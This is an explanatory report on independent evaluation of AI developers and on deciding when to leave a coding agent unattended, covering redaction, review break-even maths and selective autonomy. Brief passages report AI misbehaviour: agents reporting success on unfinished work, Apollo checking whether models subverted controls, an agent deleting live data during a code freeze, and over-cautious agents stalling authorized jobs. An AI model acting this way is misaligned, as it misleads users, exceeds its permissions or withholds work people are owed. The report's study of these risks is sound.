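*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised.

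Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company.

Restrictions on talking to staff may be more limiting. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx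 says employees point out what evaluators are missing.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but the restrictions could determine what the evaluators find. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo may be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users. If so, finding no evidence that they can would be much less reassuring than the same result from a team that had looked everywhere it wanted to.

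These projects could still produce evidence relevant to unattended work. Apollo plans to examine whether models have tried to subvert controls while doing real jobs inside OpenAI, rather than benchmark tasks. Transluce's review also provides a limited form of the outside checking that internal benchmarks lack, though it covers alignment tests and not Expert-SWE.

### Redaction in practice

If a developer can redact an independent evaluation, readers may see the evaluator's conclusions without the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers catch up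 or move faster.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't weigh the missing evidence themselves. METR says much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

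Redaction is not always so extensive. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. In an earlier review of OpenAI's work, METR (2025) made one material edit: it removed a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. The edit did not change METR's conclusions.

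SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a written policy that developers may not redact its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. It also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Benchmark scores should rarely need redaction, because an evaluator could publish how often an agent succeeded, how many times it tried and what went wrong without revealing how the developer trained the model.

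Delays in publishing findings are harder to judge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit. But if an agent often submits unfinished work and reports success, customers already using it overnight would want to know at once.

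### Credits and timing

Evaluators also depend on developers for resources. METR is funded by donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But those companies have given it access to models and "significant free tokens". Its time-horizon tests involve 228 tasks with six attempts each, or 1,368 runs per model. At $26.54 a run, Claude Fable 5.2's cost per task at maximum effort on Artificial Analysis' index, testing one model would cost about $36,000. METR's longest tasks could well cost more per run.

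Free tokens give a company something it could withdraw, though not control over the results. Refusing them might leave outside evaluators with smaller tests and wider margins of error. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the companies they evaluate. By that standard, it would be better if the tokens came from a fund that no single developer controlled.

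An outsider without early access can't test a model until it is released, so the developer's scores are often the only ones available on launch day. Someone choosing an agent that week has to rely on them or wait. Agreements with developers can remove this delay. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had access to each company's most capable internal models at the time and to some of the models' written reasoning. But evaluators usually have to accept conditions on what they publish in exchange for early access, whereas they can test what they like if they wait for the public release.

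Neither early access nor an independent harness prevents an agent from passing public tasks from memory. CAIS and OpenAI ran the same public tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, so both would credit an agent that remembered a fix from its training data. Ganhotra cites earlier research on two simple coding tests, in which models did much better on the problems that most resembled their training data. An evaluator can reduce this effect by using problems newer than the model or by keeping some tasks private, as SecureBio does. But running a model through its developer's service gives the developer the text of every task, including the private ones.

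### Defects that developers found themselves

Developers have found some of the worst faults in the tests they use. OpenAI published evidence of faults in both SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create, and SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended. It reported that the description of one SWE-Bench Pro task specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

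Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, but OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16.4%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It had no model to promote, so the most likely reason its estimate was lower is that OpenAI examined the tasks more thoroughly. Few outside organizations could afford an audit that thorough.

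Outsiders found other problems first or examined them more closely. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro about a month before OpenAI withdrew its support, and METR asked maintainers whether they would accept code that had passed the tests. OpenAI's engineers and its AI agents disagreed on about a quarter of the suspicious SWE-Bench Pro tasks. If OpenAI published its verdict on each task, outsiders could check the disputed tasks and calculate scores without the faulty ones.

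## How can a user decide whether to leave an agent unattended?

An agent can make mistakes and still be worth leaving unattended, because checking its work also costs money. To decide whether to review a certain kind of job, a user needs to estimate how often the agent fails at it, how much a failure costs and how many failures a reviewer would catch.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the agent's failure rate, d the share of failures a reviewer would catch, L the average loss from a failure that gets through and c the cost of reviewing one job. Without review, the expected loss per job is pL. With review, the company pays c and still loses p(1 − d)L on the failures the reviewer misses. Review therefore prevents an average loss of pdL, and skipping it makes financial sense only if:

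c > p × d × L

Suppose an engineer at the subscription company spends $30 worth of time reviewing a billing change. The review catches 90% of faults, and each fault that reaches customers costs $2,000. The company should skip review only if p, the probability that the agent's change is faulty, is below 30/(0.9 × 2,000), or 1.67%, which means the agent must succeed more than 98.3% of the time.

If the other figures stay the same, the required success rate depends on the loss:

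| Failure | Loss | Success rate needed to skip review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on a button | $50 | 33.3% |
| Error in an internal report | $200 | 83.3% |
| Faulty billing change | $2,000 | 98.3% |
| Faulty tax filing | $20,000 | 99.8% |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at all four jobs could change labels and write internal reports unattended, but someone should check its billing changes and tax filings. The rule only helps a user decide whether to review the work, and an agent that gets a third of the labels right may not be worth using.

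*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this kind of comparison the standard cost-loss model. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a version in which the work still has a probability r of being wrong after review. Review is worthwhile if the probability that unreviewed work is correct is below 1 − r − c/L. At the company's break-even point, r is 0.17% and c/L is 1.5%, which again gives 98.3%. If reviewers introduce mistakes, r rises and review becomes less worthwhile.

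The average loss per failure can obscure a rare but very large loss. If 99 failures cost $100 each and one costs $190,000, the average is about $2,000, but review prevents little of the total loss unless the reviewer catches the expensive failure. A small company might not survive a $190,000 loss, so it could reasonably pay for review even when the rule favours skipping it. It could also limit the damage, for example by capping the refunds an agent can issue.

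### How many clean runs are enough?

The company can estimate the failure rate p by testing the agent on its own jobs. If the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. When no run fails, setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The company therefore needs about 180 runs without a failure to bring the bound down to 1.67%. By the exact formula, it needs only three for the button labels and about 1,800 for the tax filings.

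*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) does a similar calculation for checking AI-written drafts. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten hours to deal with if missed. Checking is then worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and it takes 352 clean drafts to establish that the rate is that low.

If the agent fails once during the billing test, the company needs about 285 runs to support the same limit, or about 380 if it fails twice. For a looser limit of 5% at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests reinforcement learning systems, gives 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. The company should choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the agent seem safer than it is.

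Even a good enough agent will often fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1%, it has only a 16% chance of completing 180 runs without a failure. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. In its example, an agent has to succeed 85% of the time, but after 50 trials the confidence interval extends down to 78.9%. The company should then keep reviewing while it collects more evidence.

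These calculations assume that the test jobs are representative of future ones and that the company grades them correctly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that such guarantees depend on assumptions that the tests do not check. Suppose all 180 runs involved monthly subscriptions, and the company then starts selling annual ones. If a tenth of new tickets concern annual subscriptions and the agent fails a fifth of those, it fails at least 2% of all new tickets, which is too high even if it never fails on the monthly ones.

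If the test included both kinds of ticket and only the mix has changed, the company can recalculate the average using the new proportions, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests. It can't do this for a kind of ticket it never tested. If the model or harness changes, the old runs become much weaker evidence.

### A test on the company's own work

The subscription company could begin with 60 recent tickets from its private codebase, which would largely avoid training contamination. It should choose them at random and include tickets that staff abandoned or had to redo, because using only tickets that went smoothly would make the agent look better.

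Staff should write down what would count as acceptable before anyone sees the agent's work, because they may otherwise be tempted to fit the criteria to what the agent did. For the mid-month cancellation ticket, the criteria might be that invoices are correct for monthly and annual customers and that past invoices stay the same. If the ticket doesn't specify a formula, the agent may be right to ask a question rather than change the code.

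The agent should get the ticket as the employee originally wrote it, along with the model, harness, effort setting, permissions and time limit it would have overnight. It should work on a copy of the code and database from before the repair, with no access to the employee's solution.

Each ticket needs several runs, because one success is little evidence of a high pass^k. In some runs, the company could reword the ticket or make a tool fail, as Rabanser and colleagues did. But three runs of 60 tickets are less informative than 180 different tickets. If the agent always gets the same result on a given ticket, seeing no failures puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 5% instead of 1.67%.

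Reviewers should judge a mix of the agent's and employees' changes without knowing who wrote which. Lijo recommends a blind audit of finished work done with and without AI, which also shows how many errors the company already lets through. If employees' billing changes fail 3% of the time at the same cost, the company should review those too under the break-even rule.

For each failure, the company should record what it would have cost, whether someone could have undone it, and whether the agent reported it. The break-even rule depends on these costs as well as the failure rate.

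Reviewing 180 results at $30 each would cost $5,400. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.5%, skipping review saves $30 per job but adds an average loss of $9, a net saving of $21. The savings would cover the cost of the test after about 257 jobs. A company with ten such jobs a month would take more than two years to run that many, and by then it would probably be using a different model.

Reviewing the agent's ordinary work at first and counting the failures would be cheaper, since the company has to review that work anyway. Because the engineer misses a tenth of the faults, the company would need to review about 200 jobs without finding a failure, instead of 180.

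### Letting the agent act alone on some jobs

A company can use selective autonomy, where the agent handles some cases alone and sends the rest to a person. This can make an agent useful even if its average failure rate is too high for it to handle every case alone.

Suppose an agent fails 5% of billing jobs and sends the fifth of jobs it is least confident about to a reviewer. If its confidence is informative, it might fail 21% of those jobs and only 1% of the others, which still averages 5%. If its confidence is uninformative, it fails 5% of both groups. Using the earlier figures for cost, loss and the reviewer's success, the expected cost per job is:

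| Policy | Expected cost per job |
|---|---|
| Review nothing | $100.00 |
| Review everything | $40.00 |
| Review the least confident fifth, informative confidence | $30.40 |
| Review the least confident fifth, uninformative confidence | $88.00 |

Selective autonomy fails with uninformative confidence, even if it is well calibrated, because the jobs that nobody checks are no safer than average.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested selective autonomy on medical records. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states how confident it is, and answers below a chosen confidence threshold go to a clinician.

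The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. If the agent handles a share s of cases alone with accuracy a, and reviewers resolve the rest with accuracy h, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is:

R = s × a + (1 − s) × h

No clinicians took part, so the researchers assumed that h was 90%. The target for R was 76%. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target:

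| System | Accuracy alone | Sent to review | Estimated R | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence values separated right answers from wrong ones less well. To allow for chance, the researchers chose each threshold so that R was at least 81% on the first half of the cases. If cases had been picked for review at random, either system would have needed almost half of them reviewed to reach that figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of full review met the requirement.

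The reviewer's accuracy also limits what the arrangement can achieve. No system reached 90% accuracy on the cases it kept, at any threshold, so R could never exceed the 90% accuracy assumed for the reviewer. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the reviewer's assumed accuracy, h, to 80%, the highest target that any system could meet while still handling some cases alone was 77.5%. Reviewers' real accuracy is uncertain, and the cases an agent sends them may be harder than average for people too.

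A target of 76% is also very low for unattended work. If mistakes in these audits cost as much as faulty billing changes, the break-even rule would require someone to review every case from all 16 systems. Selective autonomy might work much better on easier jobs, but this study covers only one kind of work.

When reviewers are short of time, they should consider how much money review could save as well as confidence. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that the cheapest policy is to review the cases where review is expected to save the most. If review is equally effective for both, a job with a 1% chance of losing $20,000 (an expected loss of $200) should be reviewed before one with a 10% chance of losing $500 (an expected loss of $50).

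### The limits of review

Review that works in a trial can fail when a company gives the agent more work. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, gives a hypothetical example in which 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe and each one that gets through costs $200. Reviewers can check 600 actions a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. At 300 actions a day, they check everything, and the expected annual loss is $32,850. At 1,644 actions a day, 5.5 times as many, they can check only about a third, and the expected annual loss is 25 times as large, at $827,820.

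The company also has to check whether its reviewers catch 90% of faults. It can plant known errors in the agent's work, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers find. If they catch all of 29 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors like those. To be equally confident that they catch at least 95%, it would need them to catch all of 59. Srivastava would also require new evidence before giving an agent more authority, because results from a system in which a person approves every refund don't show what happens without that approval.

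Reviewers who trust an agent too much may check too little. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment involved only one AI model and no people, but it is directly relevant to companies that plan to have one agent check another overnight.

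Lijo's model of checking also suggests that overestimating an agent's error rate is safer than underestimating it. In the example with ten-hour errors, underestimating a high error rate by a factor of ten adds about 34 minutes per task, including the time to deal with missed errors, while overestimating it by the same factor adds about seven. This comparison leaves out queues, however. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that a longer check makes other jobs wait, so the total time counted for review should include those delays as well as the reviewer's time.

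### Stopping when something is missing

Without relying on the agent's confidence, software can sometimes detect that a job is unsafe to continue. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes "informed abstention", in which an agent pauses before an action if it lacks necessary information, can't confirm the current state of a system or doesn't have permission. The agent says what is missing, then asks for it, makes one limited check or hands the job to a person. For example, an agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" should ask which Sarah and how much.

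They tested the idea in 144 simulated personnel and IT scenarios with seven models. In 120 scenarios, the agent should have stopped. In the other 24, it had everything it needed and should have gone ahead. The researchers compared agents with no special instructions, agents whose prompt told them when to pause, and agents whose actions had to pass a separate software check:

| Model | Method | Correctly stopped | Correctly went ahead |
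|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No instructions | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | Software check | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No instructions | 61.7% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software check | 90.0% | 79.2% |

With the prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorized jobs, because it kept asking for permission that the user had already given. The Gemini models and GPT-5.4-mini did not have this problem. Across all seven models, the software check stopped the agent in 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous scenarios and let it complete 75% to 92% of the authorized jobs. The researchers suggest that in many of the remaining hazardous scenarios, the agent refused without calling a tool, which their measure didn't count as a stop.

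This evidence is promising but preliminary. With only 24 authorized jobs, a result of 91.7% is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 98%. An AI model generated most of the 144 scenarios as variations on 24 originals, so they are less diverse than 144 separate cases would be. The software check also relies on an AI model to judge whether the user has given permission.

Unnecessary pauses also cause problems. If the subscription company gives an agent 20 authorized jobs a night, rates like these would leave about two to five of them unfinished in the morning. That hardly matters for button labels, but it matters a great deal if the invoices have to go out at six. Any test should report the completion rate alongside the failure rate, because an agent can avoid errors such as wrong invoices by not doing the work.

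### Reliability profiles

A company also needs a record of which jobs its evidence covers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes a standard document for each agent in use, describing how independently the agent works, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. For the subscription company, a profile might allow the agent to draft and test billing changes but not to merge them, issue refunds or write to the live database.

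The draft ranks actions largely by how hard they are to undo, from reading data to moving money, changing access rights and creating other agents. Under the draft, the profile should also reflect what happens in practice. If a person is supposed to approve every important action but the logs show that they approve everything without thinking, the agent should be classified as more autonomous.

A profile can be based on the company's own documents, tests the company runs or tests by an independent assessor. Testing matters because the software may not follow a written rule. For example, testing the Replit agent's permissions might have shown that it could still delete live data during the code freeze.

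The draft's example profile for a coding agent expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change significantly. A small company may not be able to collect 180 new results in a month, so it might have to run a few new tests and keep reviewing a random sample of jobs. A small sample can miss a problem for some time. If the company has 100 jobs a month and reviews ten, and the failure rate rises to 5%, it has about a 37% chance of catching a failure in the first month.

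Evidence supports parts of this proposal, such as the reliability metrics, but not yet profiles as a whole. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that work without supervision, but warn that developers could improve the scores without fixing the underlying problems. The draft leaves open how consistently different reviewers would classify the same agent and which measures best predict real incidents. It includes a plan to stop or change course if profiles prove too expensive or don't help companies make decisions.
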